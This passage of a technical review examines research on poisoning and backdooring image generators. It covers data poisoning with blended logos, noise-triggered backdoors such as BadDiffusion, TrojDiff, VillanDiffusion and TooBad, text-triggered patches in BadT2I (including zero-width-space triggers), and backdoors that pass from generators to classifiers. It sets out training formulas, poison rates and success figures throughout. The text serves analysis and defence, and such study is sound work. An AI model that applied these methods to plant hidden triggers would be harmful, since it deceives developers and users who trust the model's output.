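The poisoning program works in three stages. First, it teaches SDXL to draw the logo, using DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that ties a few pictures of one subject to an unusual word. For the invented logos, 20 to 30 pictures were enough.

Next, the program looks for a natural place to put the logo. It adds a little noise to the original picture, then has the retrained SDXL remove the noise under a prompt that asks for the logo. It does this three times by default, and the logo gradually appears somewhere plausible, such as on a backpack. A detector then searches for anything that looks like a logo and compares it with reference images. These edits also change the rest of the picture, so the program uses them mainly to find the location.

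In the last stage, the program goes back to the original picture, redraws only the chosen area, and zooms in to sharpen the details. An add-on model matches the logo to the picture's style, so a yellow logo doesn't stay yellow in a black-and-white photograph. If the detector can't find the logo after several attempts, the program discards the picture. Smooth scenes such as snowfields often failed, so Jang and colleagues favoured visually complex pictures in the larger of their two collections.

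To test whether people would notice the blended logos, the researchers showed each participant 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time, and asked which were suitable for training. Participants knew that some had been manipulated. They flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures as manipulated, whether or not these contained a blended logo. They easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted on at random, and a plus stamped in the corner is much more like those than like the blended logos.

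### How often the logo came back

Jang and colleagues used a set of 78 tarot cards and 3,000 pictures from a collection made with the image generator Midjourney. They tested eight invented logos and six real ones that SDXL could not already draw, including those of Meta and NVIDIA. The table gives averages for the invented logos in fine-tuned SDXL models. They measured the marker rate, which they call the logo inclusion rate, on 100 pictures per model, generated from new prompts that don't mention a logo. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

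| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney: marker rate | Midjourney: first epoch with a logo | Tarot: marker rate | Tarot: first epoch with a logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 28.0 | 14.3% | 82.3 |
| 50% | 25.6% | 19.5 | 21.3% | 42.5 |
| 100% | 45.0% | 10.4 | 39.7% | 28.0 |

Jang and colleagues found the first epoch with a logo by generating four pictures after every epoch and running the detector on them. The results seem to conflict with the marker rates, which they measured after 20 epochs for Midjourney and 50 for tarot. At a 25% share, 10.5% of the Midjourney pictures had the logo after 20 epochs, but the logo first appeared in the four-picture test after 28 epochs on average. The likely reason is that some logos were much easier to learn than others, which doesn't show in an average over eight logos. The four-picture test also used only one prompt for each collection.

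In all six cases, the share of generated pictures with the marker was only 40% to 57% of the share of training pictures with it. Even when every training picture contained the logo, more than half of the generated ones apparently didn't. Pan and colleagues found the opposite with false labels, which amplified the marker.

Some of the shortfall may come from the detector missing logos. People and GPT-4o confirmed 85% of the logos it reported, but they checked only pictures in which it had found one, so the check doesn't measure how many it missed. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it can overlook highly stylised logos.

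The training method probably also contributed. The original SDXL couldn't draw these logos, and the researchers fine-tuned it only through a small LoRA add-on, for a limited number of epochs. The logo also changed size, position and style from picture to picture. A plus sign that is identical in every picture should be easier to learn.

Jang and colleagues report that a model trained on images with randomly pasted logos drew the logo prominently, much like a watermark. This is a hint that a marker can spread with true labels and no trigger, since it is the part of their work closest to a stamped plus with true captions. They reject the method because anyone would notice the logo, and they describe the result in words without giving a marker rate.

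The blended logos also worked on other generators. When every training picture was marked, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had marker rates of 27.6% on the Midjourney set and 44.9% on the tarot set, and FLUX had rates of 23.9% and 33.9%. Jang and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, which differ in design and resolution. FLUX is a flow-based model, so the result shows that this kind of poisoning isn't confined to diffusion models in the narrow sense.

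Poisoning barely lowered the models' scores. On the Midjourney set, a score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.314 to 0.313, and on the tarot set, a score for how well they matched the style fell from 0.880 to 0.872. A user who checked only these scores would have no reason to suspect the training data.

### What do such high shares say about scraped data?

These experiments provide little evidence about web-scale collections. Jang and colleagues describe their Midjourney experiment as a test on large-scale data, but they used only 3,000 pictures out of 1.2 million. The smallest share of marked pictures they tried without a trigger was 25%, which is 2,500 times the 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues considered cheap to control in a web-scale collection. If the marker rate in generated pictures stayed at a little under half the marked share at lower shares, marking 0.01%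 of the training pictures would put the logo on about one generated picture in 20,000.

The threat is much more realistic for small fine-tuning sets. A quarter of the tarot set is about 20 pictures, and the company in the scenario controls all 78.

An attacker can also succeed with a smaller share of marked pictures by linking the logo to certain words. In one version, Jang and colleagues added the phrase "4K, high quality" only to the captions of marked pictures. In the other, they put the logo only into pictures whose captions included a particular word, such as "backpack".

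| Poison rate | Marker rate with "4K, high quality" | Marker rate with "backpack" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

Marking 5% of the pictures and adding the phrase worked as well as marking all of them without the phrase. The phrase acts as a trigger, but many people type it anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to be present when someone uses the model.

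If only marked pictures have "4K, high quality" in their captions, then every training picture with that phrase has the logo, so the right baseline for a prompt with the phrase is 100%. All the marker rates in that column are below that, although they look like strong amplification next to the poison rate for the whole set.

Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered pictures generated by a poisoned one. In four trials, the first model's marker rates were 51%, 48%, 43% and 18%, and the second model's were 43%, 41%, 35% and 7%. In the first three trials, the second model's rate was more than 80% of the first's, whereas the models trained directly on marked pictures had marker rates only about half the share of marked pictures in their training data. The researchers attribute the difference to the use of other logos, but the detector could also explain part of it. If it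 misses the same proportion of logos in both models' pictures, the misses cancel out in the ratio of the two rates, but they still lower a detected rate relative to the known share of marked training pictures.

### Attacked digits and a nearly proportional result

Under the mixture argument, a generator that has learned its data perfectly would produce the marker in the same share of its images as carried it in the training data. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, came closer to this than Jang and colleagues did, though with a different kind of alteration. They slightly changed each of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set so that a classifier would mislabel it. A 3 might still look like a 3 to a person while the classifier labeled it an 8. The change was different for every picture, so it was not a fixed marker, but the digits kept their true labels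 and there was no trigger.

The method succeeded on 51,918 digits. A diffusion model trained only on these produced digits that the classifier misread 93.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model trained on the ordinary digits.

Beerens and colleagues then trained six models on sets in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the digits were altered. They generated 1,000 digits with each model, and the classifier's accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the altered share. A straight line between the results at 0% and 100% would give an accuracy of about 81% when 20% of the digits are altered. The researchers' explanation, as in the mixture argument, is that every training picture carries equal weight.

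The conditions favoured a proportional result. The researchers trained the models from scratch on small, simple pictures, altered the same share of every class, and describe a sampling procedure without guidance. They also tested the output with the same classifier that the alterations were designed to fool. That classifier is a fair way to measure whether the alterations survive training, but another might have read more of the digits correctly. The smallest nonzero share was 20%, so the experiment doesn't test the low rates that matter for web data.

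### Changing which features occur together

An attacker may be able to change what a prompt produces without changing how often the marker appears overall. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) alter only how often two features occur together.

Suppose 10% of a collection's pictures already carry a plus and 10% show a dog, with no connection between the two. Then 1% of the pictures are dogs with a plus. The attacker replaces some pictures until the collection looks like this:

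| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with a plus | 1% | 5% |
| Dog without a plus | 9% | 5% |
| Other subject with a plus | 9% | 5% |
| Other subject without a plus | 81% | 85% |

A developer who counts dogs and pluses separately will find 10% of each, as before. But half of the dogs now have a plus, so the baseline marker rate for the prompt "dog" has risen from 10% to 50%. In general, the attacker adds some share $\varepsilon$ to the first and last rows and subtracts it from the middle two. Each feature's total includes one row that gains $\varepsilon$ and one that loses it, so the totals don't change.

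Mohus and colleagues tested the method with a GAN and a diffusion model on small photographs of faces, and with the GAN alone on photographs of food. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each comparison. They measured the link between two features with a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. For high cheekbones and being male, the correlation in the generated faces rose from −0.135 to 0.440 in the GAN and from −0.063 to 0.161 in the diffusion model. For an open mouth and lipstick, it rose from 0.131 to 0.483 in the GAN and from 0.018 to 0.201 in the diffusion model.

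The output often changed less than the training data did. In the worked example for cheekbones, the attacker replaces 70,170 of 121,599 pictures, which would raise the training correlation from −0.25 to about 0.94. It is unclear whether the actual training data shifted that much, because the replacements came from a reserve of only about 40,500 pictures, too few for the example unless the researchers used some more than once.

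Another test varied the attacker's share of the data in steps of 5%. The effect on the generated faces grew fairly steadily with that share and was statistically significant above 10%.

The attack seems to have left the frequency of each feature unchanged, as intended, since the researchers found no significant difference between clean and poisoned models. But the models varied so much that this test could easily have missed a real change. In the worked example, 45% of the training faces have high cheekbones. In the 20 GANs whose results Mohus and colleagues list individually, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, and half of the models were below 21%. So a generator can get a proportion badly wrong whether or not it has been attacked. Some of the variation could be due to the classifier that judged the faces, because high cheekbones are a matter of degree,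 unlike the presence of a plus.

Mohus and colleagues also say that clean and poisoned models produce images of nearly identical quality. Their statistical tests support this for the diffusion model but not for the GAN, whose FID was significantly worse after both attacks on faces. A developer with no clean model for comparison would probably not notice the difference.

### Unsafe pictures without an attacker

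The largest of these experiments involved no attack. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied how far unsafe training pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, lead to unsafe output. They trained the same flow matching model from scratch on different training mixtures and gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share in training | Number of unsafe pictures | Unsafe share in output |
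|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The study varied the share of unsafe pictures separately from their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 8 million pictures and 26.2% when it held 1 million. With the share held at 1.2%, going from 8 million pictures to 1 million made no significant difference, although the smallest collection did worse. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of documents was enough to plant a trigger in a language model. The image generator study indicates that the share matters more than the number when the content has no trigger.

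Friedrich and colleagues had to repeat unsafe pictures many times to make them 9.6% of the largest collection. In the collection of 1 million, they reached the same share without repeating any, and the unsafe output was almost the same.

They describe this result as a 17-fold amplification, because 20.6% of the output was unsafe when only 1.2% of the training pictures were. That ratio is a misleading measure of the unsafe pictures' effect, because the model trained without them already produced 16.6% unsafe output. Adding them raised the rate by only about four percentage points. The prompts also asked mostly for unsafe subjects, and unsafe pictures must have made up far more than 1.2% of the training pictures that resembled those prompts.

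Nothing in the simple mixture argument corresponds to the 16.6%. Removing every picture that any of four safety classifiers flagged reduced it only to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the generator combines harmless elements into something unsafe.

With the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training mixture. This seems to conflict with the logos that appeared on ordinary backpacks, but the captions may explain the difference. A caption for a violent picture usually mentions the violence, so the model can learn to draw it only when prompted to. Jang and colleagues kept captions that didn't mention the logo, so their models had no such cue.

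### Why marked images ruined a medical GAN

In one experiment, the marked pictures damaged the whole generator. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, simulated four hospitals jointly training a GAN on photographs of skin. Each hospital had 1,000 pictures and its own discriminator, and shared only its generator, which a server averaged with the others after each round. As in the medical experiment described earlier, one hospital stamped a 16-pixel block of random colours in the corner of all its pictures.

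The generated pictures stopped looking like skin, and the FID rose from 122 to 394. The pictures had no medical value, which was the attacker's aim. A perfect generator for the pooled pictures would have drawn the block a quarter of the time.

The cause was the discriminator at the malicious hospital. All the hospital's real pictures had the block and the generated ones didn't, so the discriminator could tell them apart from the corner alone. Jin and Li observed that its error fell almost to zero at the start of training. A discriminator that makes almost no errors gives the generator little useful information about how to improve. The hospital's generator therefore deteriorated, and averaging spread the damage to the others.

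The separate discriminators probably made this worse. At the malicious hospital, a picture needs the block to pass as real, while at the other three the block marks it as fake, so no single generator can fool all four discriminators. If one discriminator were trained on the pooled pictures, a quarter of the real ones would have the block, and the generator could match that proportion. Poisoned GANs don't always collapse, since the ones that Mohus and colleagues poisoned kept working.

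A diffusion model has no discriminator to exploit the marker, and stamped pictures affect the average training error only in proportion to their share of the training set. The network still gets a useful correction from each unstamped picture.

When Jin and Li switched to a more stable form of GAN training, the FID fell to 110, slightly better than without the attack, but some generated pictures still contained the coloured block. They don't report what share of the pictures contained it, so we can't compare that share with the expected 25%.

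### How good is the one-to-one prediction?

The table compares the measured shares with the prediction that the output share equals the share of training pictures that were altered. For the unsafe pictures, it gives the increase over the model trained without any.

| Experiment | Altered share in training | Affected share in output | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beerens and colleagues, digits | 20% to 100% | Roughly in proportion, 93.6% at the top | Close |
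| Jang and colleagues, Midjourney | 25%, 50%, 100% | 10.5%, 25.6%, 45.0% | About half |
| Jang and colleagues, tarot | 25%, 50%, 100% | 14.3%, 21.3%, 39.7% | About half |
| Friedrich and colleagues, about 8 million pictures | 1.2%, 5.0%, 9.6% | 4.0, 8.9 and 9.8 points more | Higher, then about equal |
| Jin and Li, ordinary GAN training | 25% | No rate, generator failed | Not applicable |

Mohus and colleagues measured correlations, so their results don't fit in the table, but they too found that the output usually changed less than the training data.

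The prediction works best where its assumptions hold, as they did for the digit models, which were trained from scratch on data where the altered pictures made up the same share of every class. The logo models had only limited fine-tuning to learn something new. For the unsafe pictures, the share in the whole collection was the wrong baseline because the prompts mostly asked for unsafe content. A similar mismatch makes the figures for "4K, high quality" look like amplification.

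If an attacker stamps a plus on 5% of a collection, spread evenly over all subjects, and the captions don't mention it, these results suggest that the plus would appear in around 5% of generated images, or perhaps half that after a short fine-tuning. A much higher rate would be surprising, because guidance has little to amplify when the plus is equally common under every prompt. If the attacker stamps only images of dogs, the rate for dogs could be far higher, as it was when Pan and colleagues tied their marker to one class.

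## How does this differ from backdoors that need a trigger?

A generator that has learned to put a plus sign on dogs can do so for anyone who asks for a dog. A backdoor in the strict sense has no effect until a trigger appears in the model's input, so a developer could look at thousands of ordinary pictures from a backdoored model and find nothing wrong. Eight of the nine attacks in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues are backdoors of this kind.

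A text-to-image model receives two inputs, the random noise it starts from and the prompt, and an attacker can hide a trigger in either. The choice matters for an attacker who can only alter the training data, because that data contains captions but no starting noise.

### A trigger in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes an attack called BadDiffusion. The attacker trains or fine-tunes a diffusion model and publishes it, and a user downloads it after checking that its pictures are good. When someone adds a trigger to the starting noise, the model produces a fixed target picture instead of an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a grey box or a stop sign, 14 pixels wide, and the target was a picture such as a shoe or a hat. On larger photographs of faces, a pair of glasses triggered a picture of a cat.

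Ordinary training mixes a picture with noise. For the poisoned examples, BadDiffusion adds a third ingredient:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the target picture, the hat, and $r$ is a normal training picture with the trigger stamped on it in the same way as the plus. When there is little noise, the mixture is almost entirely the hat. At the step where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.5, it contains the hat and the stamped picture at half strength each, plus noise. By the last step the hat is almost gone, and the mixture is the stamped picture under full-strength noise. By learning to reverse this process, the network learns to produce the hat when it starts from noise containing the trigger.

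The attack also changes the answer that the network has to give. For a clean example, the right answer is the noise $\epsilon$. For a poisoned one, the formula that Chou and colleagues use simplifies to

$$\epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\;r$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is close to 1. At the noisiest steps, the network therefore has to predict the noise plus about half of the stamped picture. A data-only attacker can't arrange this. They could put hats and stamped pictures into the collection, but the ordinary training program would treat them as separate pictures and never use one as the starting point for the other.

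The table shows results from fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model for 50 passes through the data, with five targets for each trigger. The similarity score (SSIM) is 1 when the generated picture matches the target exactly and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common. The FID scores are for pictures generated without the trigger.

| Poison rate, whole training set | Similarity to the target | FID, grey box | FID, stop sign |
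|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.27–0.65 | 8.2–9.9 | 8.1–8.8 |
| 10% | 0.92–0.99 | 8.4–11.0 | 7.4–7.8 |
| 20% | 0.99–1.00 | 8.1–12.9 | 7.7–8.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 8.4–20.1 | 7.7–8.1 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 12.3–55.4 | 7.2–8.0 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% poisoning rate is enough in most settings, but at that rate their fine-tuned models reproduced the targets only partly. Longer training can improve this. When they trained from scratch for 400 passes with the grey box, a 5% rate gave a similarity of at least 0.999 for both targets they tried, though the FID rose to about 18. Results at 5% also seem to vary between runs. For the grey box and the hat, one fine-tuned model scored 0.31 and another, apparently trained the same way, scored 0.68.

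A poisoned model may pass a quality check, since most of the poisoned models have better (lower) FID scores than the original model. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training. As a control, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on clean pictures. They report an FID of about 28.59 and call it better than the original's 14.83, but it is higher and therefore worse. The control therefore doesn't show whether poisoning reduced the models' quality.

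Lin and colleagues repeated the attack with mixed results. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, the mean squared error between the output and the target was 0.02, somewhat worse than the 0.003 to 0.009 in the original study. On faces, the attack mostly failed. At a 50% poison rate, the error was 0.26. The original study reported 0.00002, and 0.39 for its model without a backdoor. Lin and colleagues trained for half as many passes and think more training might help.

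The near-perfect scores at high poison rates are not comparable with the marker rates of attacks without a trigger. In the poisoned data, the trigger always leads to the target, so the right baseline is 100%, as it was for the logos tied to "4K, high quality". The poison rate only affects how well the network learns this connection.

### What did later noise attacks change?

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) widened the choice of targets. Its model can draw one fixed picture, varied pictures of one class from the training data, or varied pictures of a class outside that data. The attacker either blends a trigger picture $\delta$ into the starting noise $\epsilon$, giving $(1-\gamma)\delta+\gamma\epsilon$ for a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, or puts a small patch on one part of the noise. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time when the target was a class from outside the training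 data. However, TrojDiff uses a special sampling procedure for triggered noise, so the attacker has to control how those pictures are generated as well as how the model is trained.

BadDiffusion does not change the sampler, but it works poorly with some faster samplers. With the stop sign as both trigger and target and a 10% poison rate, the error was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM, a faster one. A model without the backdoor had an error of 0.148, so switching to DDIM almost disabled the attack.

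Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, trace the problem to samplers that add no fresh noise during sampling. Their formula makes the trigger's correction twice as large for these samplers. They also extend the attack to models with other noise schedules and to triggers in captions. When Lin and colleagues tried VillanDiffusion with three faster samplers, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.14. But they had trained the model with the setting for samplers that add noise, and this mismatch could explain much of the increase.

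Pan and colleagues and Jang and colleagues obtained marked pictures by poisoning data, which contradicts another claim in the *VillanDiffusion* article, that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models. The article's reason is that these models learn the score function (the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more likely) and not the distribution of the data itself. This is a poor reason, because the score function depends on the distribution, so adding a plus to some of the pictures changes both. The claim is much more plausible for triggers in the starting noise, since stamping pictures doesn't change the noise that the program draws.

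Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, reduced the number of poisoned pictures by choosing the trigger more carefully. Before planting anything, they search for a trigger $\delta$ that already pushes the clean model towards the target $y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon - M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,\,t)\right\|^2$$

The first two terms give the target with the amount of noise expected at step $t$. The last term, $M_\theta(\epsilon+\delta,t)$, is the partly finished picture that the clean model reaches at that step when it starts from noise containing the trigger. If the two are close, the model needs only a small change to produce the target. Truong and Le also limit how many values the trigger may alter and by how much, which makes it hard to see in the noise.

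According to the paper, the attack had success rates above 85% on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned pictures, or 0.5% of the training set, whereas earlier attacks typically needed 10%. With 5% poisoned, the success rate reached nearly 100% within three to five passes through the data.

TooBad keeps VillanDiffusion's altered training, so the 0.5% is not an estimate of what an attacker who controls only the data would need. An attacker who runs the training can poison any number of pictures without anyone inspecting them, so a lower rate mainly saves time and reduces the risk of damaging the model's ordinary output. The search also requires the clean model or a similar one. An attacker whose marker is a plain "+" has nothing equivalent to optimise, because they want people to see that shape.

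### A word that switches on a patch

The closest relative of the plus attack is the pixel backdoor in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, which adds a patch when the prompt contains an extra word. It is part of a set of attacks called BadT2I. The attacker fine-tunes a text-to-image model with two errors at once:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z^{+}_t,t,c_{\text{trigger}})-\epsilon\big\|^2+(1-\lambda)\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

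In the first term, $z^{+}_t$ is the compressed, noisy version of a picture with the patch, and $c_{\text{trigger}}$ is its caption with the trigger added. This is ordinary training on marked pictures. The second term uses unmarked pictures with normal captions and penalises the model for departing from $\hat\epsilon$, the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model. This keeps the patch out of ordinary pictures and preserves the model's other abilities.

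Only the second error requires access to the training program. An attacker who controls only the data can use unmarked pictures with trigger-free captions as a rough substitute, though these guide the model less directly than a frozen copy does. The "4K, high quality" logos show that ordinary training on such a mixture can work.

An input picture could also serve as a trigger if the generator accepts one, such as a sketch that fixes the layout. Each training example would then contain a sketch, a caption and a finished picture, so an attacker could put a small mark on some of the sketches and a plus sign on the matching finished pictures. Ordinary training, with no change to the loss, should teach the generator to add the plus sign when the sketch has the mark.

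A text trigger can be very hard to notice. When Lin and colleagues tested the pixel backdoor, their trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. Someone who copied a prompt containing it from a website would get the patch in their image without knowing why.

### Is a patch easier to plant than other targets?

The benchmark compares four main kinds of target: a fixed image that replaces the whole picture, a patch, a replaced object (a cat where the user asked for a dog) and an added style (a black-and-white photograph). For the last three, the benchmark used GPT-4o to measure how often the target appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt the picture matched.

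BadT2I has versions for three of the four targets, so the comparison is fairly direct. The table also includes RickRolling, which retrains only the part of the model that processes the prompt, and EvilEdit, which edits the model's weights without using images.

| Target | Attack | Target appeared | Rest of the prompt preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadT2I | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Added style | BadT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% |
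| Added style | RickRolling | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| Replaced object | BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Replaced object | RickRolling | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Replaced object | EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% |

With BadT2I, the patch was the easiest target, even though it was trained for 2,000 steps and the other two targets for 8,000. Each version used 500 training pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest that the method suits targets that don't conflict with what the user asked for. A model can draw a requested dog and still add a patch in the corner, but if it draws a cat instead, it ignores part of the prompt. If that explanation is right, a plus sign should be among the easier targets to plant.

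The patch in this test was 128 pixels wide on a picture 512 pixels wide, so it covered about 6% of the area. A small plus could be harder to learn. The patch appeared in the same corner every time, as the plus would.

Lin and colleagues scored the fixed-image attacks by their distance from the target, so those results don't fit in the table. Four attacks with noise triggers had errors between 0.02 and 0.095. A version of VillanDiffusion triggered by the words "latte coffee" had an error of 0.001, but every training example was poisoned and its FID was worse than that of three of the four noise attacks. A fixed image also appears regardless of the rest of the prompt, so it is a poor way to hide a mark in normal-looking pictures.

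The only other patch attack in the benchmark, by Pan and colleagues, changes only the training data. It produced the patch less often than BadT2I, preserved just 25.7% of the remaining details in the prompt, and took about 17 hours to run, compared with seven for BadT2I.

Two of the benchmark's results should be read with some caution. The score for ordinary prompts measures whether the requested objects are present, not whether the patch is absent, so it could miss a patch that appears without the trigger. For a backdoor in the strict sense, the natural control is how often the marker appears without the trigger. The lower success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.0 may be a copying error, because the benchmark lists the same two figures, 67.7% for success and 67.09% for preserved details, for an unrelated attack that replaces objects.

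### Can an attacker ever use a noise trigger?

The main objection to noise triggers, raised by Aiken and colleagues, is that an attacker has no access to the noise on a victim's computer. The trigger won't appear in that noise by chance either. A 14-by-14-pixel box on a colour picture covers 588 values. If the trigger raises each value by 1, their sum moves 24 standard deviations from its average in random noise. Some programs let the user pick a seed, the number from which the program computes its noise, but no attacker could realistically find a seed that produces such a shift.

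An attacker could get around this by supplying the program that generates the noise. But anyone who controls that program could paste a plus sign on the finished picture and wouldn't need a backdoor.

An attacker could supply the trigger through services that accept pictures from their users. A program that repairs damaged photographs, for example, starts from the user's photograph instead of pure noise. Chou and colleagues tested BadDiffusion on pictures with added noise, missing lines or a missing box. The model repaired them when the trigger was absent and drew the attacker's target when it was present. A service that lets users send their own starting noise would be exposed in the same way.

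This reply shows that a noise trigger can work on someone else's computer, but the person who uploads the trigger is usually the attacker, who would get back a picture they had chosen in advance. That could still help the attacker get a forbidden picture past a prompt filter or embarrass the company that runs the service. A model's owner could also use a secret trigger to prove that a copy came from their model. To reach other people, the attacker would have to spread pictures that already contain the trigger and hope someone uploads one, which is more plausible when the trigger is a pair of glasses on a face than when it is a grey box.

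The objection is therefore strong for people who generate pictures from prompts on their own computers, and weaker for services that edit uploaded images. It hardly affects text triggers, because every text-to-image service accepts prompts and people often copy them from each other. An advertiser or vandal who wants strangers to see a plus sign has little use for a noise trigger in either case.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When the behaviour appears | Who sees it |
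|---|---|---|---|
| Plus without a trigger | Training pictures, sometimes labels or captions | In a share of the pictures of the affected subject | Ordinary users, and a developer who checks enough output |
| Logo tied to a common phrase | Training pictures and captions | When a prompt contains the phrase | Anyone who happens to type it |
| BadT2I pixel backdoor | Data and training loss | When a prompt contains the trigger | The attacker, or someone who copies the prompt |
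| BadDiffusion and TooBad | Data, noising process and training loss | When the starting noise contains the trigger; for BadDiffusion, also an uploaded picture | Usually only the attacker |
| VillanDiffusion | Data, noising process and training loss | When the starting noise or the caption contains the trigger | Usually the attacker, or someone who copies the caption |
| TrojDiff | Data, noising process, training loss and the sampler for triggered noise | When the attacker's sampler starts from triggered noise | Usually only the attacker |

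## Does the marker pass to models trained on generated images?

A plus that a generator draws without a trigger can become a trigger in a model trained on the generated images. Suppose a developer has too few photographs to train a classifier for ten kinds of animal, and adds generated pictures of each animal to the training set, a practice called generative data augmentation. If the generator puts a plus on many of its dogs and on no other animal, the classifier may learn to label any animal with a plus as a dog, while still working normally on photographs without one.

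Jang and colleagues had already found that a logo can pass from one generator to another trained on the first one's pictures. A classifier doesn't have to draw the plus, which should make its task easier. However, it can usually recognise a dog without the plus, so learning to link the two does less to reduce its training error.

### From the generator to the classifier

*Data-Chain Backdoor* studies an attack in three stages. First, the attacker trains a diffusion model on correctly labeled images, in which those of the target class carry a pattern. The victim then downloads the model and uses class names to generate images of every class, and those of the target class carry the pattern. Finally, the victim trains a classifier on a mix of generated and real images.

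In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers marked either all or half of the pictures in the target class, then trained the generator from scratch in the ordinary way. The classifier's training set had equal numbers of generated and real pictures. If the generator reproduced the pattern as often as it appeared in its own training data, half or a quarter of the target-class pictures in the classifier's data had the pattern. For comparison, the researchers marked the same shares of a training set that contained only real pictures.

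The experiments used several patterns from earlier attacks on classifiers. SIG adds smooth stripes that change brightness by up to 40 levels out of 255. LC makes the marked pictures harder to recognise, so the classifier relies more on the pattern. Narcissus and COMBAT use much fainter patterns, computed using a stand-in classifier. COMBAT computes a different pattern for each picture, while U-COMBAT, a new variant, uses one smoother pattern for the whole class.

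The table shows how often the pattern made a classifier choose the target class, first with marked real pictures and then with pictures from the poisoned generator.

| Pattern | All of the class marked: real → generated | Half of the class marked: real → generated |
|---|---|---|
| SIG (stripes) | 96.8% → 99.6% | 91.4% → 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% → 72.2% | 36.2% → 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% → 63.3% | 97.9% → 58.6% |
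| COMBAT | 97.7% → 75.0% | 93.3% → 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% → 79.8% | 93.3% → 65.2% |

When the whole class was marked, the stripes' success rate did not fall after passing through the generator, while the fainter patterns lost 18 to 36 points. With half the class marked, every pattern did worse through the generator than on real pictures. The researchers attribute this to a generator reproducing the pattern less consistently when it is trained on a mixture. Because the pattern was tied to one class, guidance should have made it more common in the generated images than in the training data, so some of the loss may come from fainter or distorted copies. The success rates measure only how the classifiers behaved, so they can't separate these two causes.

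The victim would have little reason to be suspicious. The classifiers trained with poisoned pictures were 94.2% to 94.6% accurate on clean ones, slightly better than a classifier trained without extra pictures (93.8%). The generators' FID scores were between 8.99 and 9.47, compared with 9.03 for an unpoisoned one.

### Why fine patterns fade

For larger photographs, the researchers used a latent diffusion model. Its encoder discards fine detail, and its denoising steps tend to remove faint patterns as if they were noise. When they trained this model from scratch, the stripes fooled the classifier 66.8% of the time and U-COMBAT did so 51.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for both on real pictures.

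Training such a generator can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion takes about one hour, and it gave success rates of 63.7% for the stripes and 46.5% for U-COMBAT. These figures somewhat overstate fine-tuning's success, because the researchers tested the classifiers with stronger patterns than in training. The COMBAT-type pattern was two and a half times as strong in testing as in training.

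Ordinary fine-tuning on the original COMBAT pattern had reached only 2.5%, and *Data-Chain Backdoor* reports three changes that raised this to 46.5%:

- The researchers designed the pattern to survive blurring, as a quick imitation of the encoder, and put the same pattern on every picture. Without this change, the success rate was 26.4%.
- They changed the loss to push the model's treatment of marked and clean pictures apart. Without this change, the rate was 38.7%.
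- They included unmarked pictures of the other classes. Without these, the rate was 0.2%.

The last result shows why the marker has to belong to one class. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on marked golf balls, it put the pattern on other objects too. The classifier can't use a pattern that appears on everything to identify the class. For the same reason, a generator that puts a plus on 30% of its pictures, regardless of subject, shouldn't create this backdoor.

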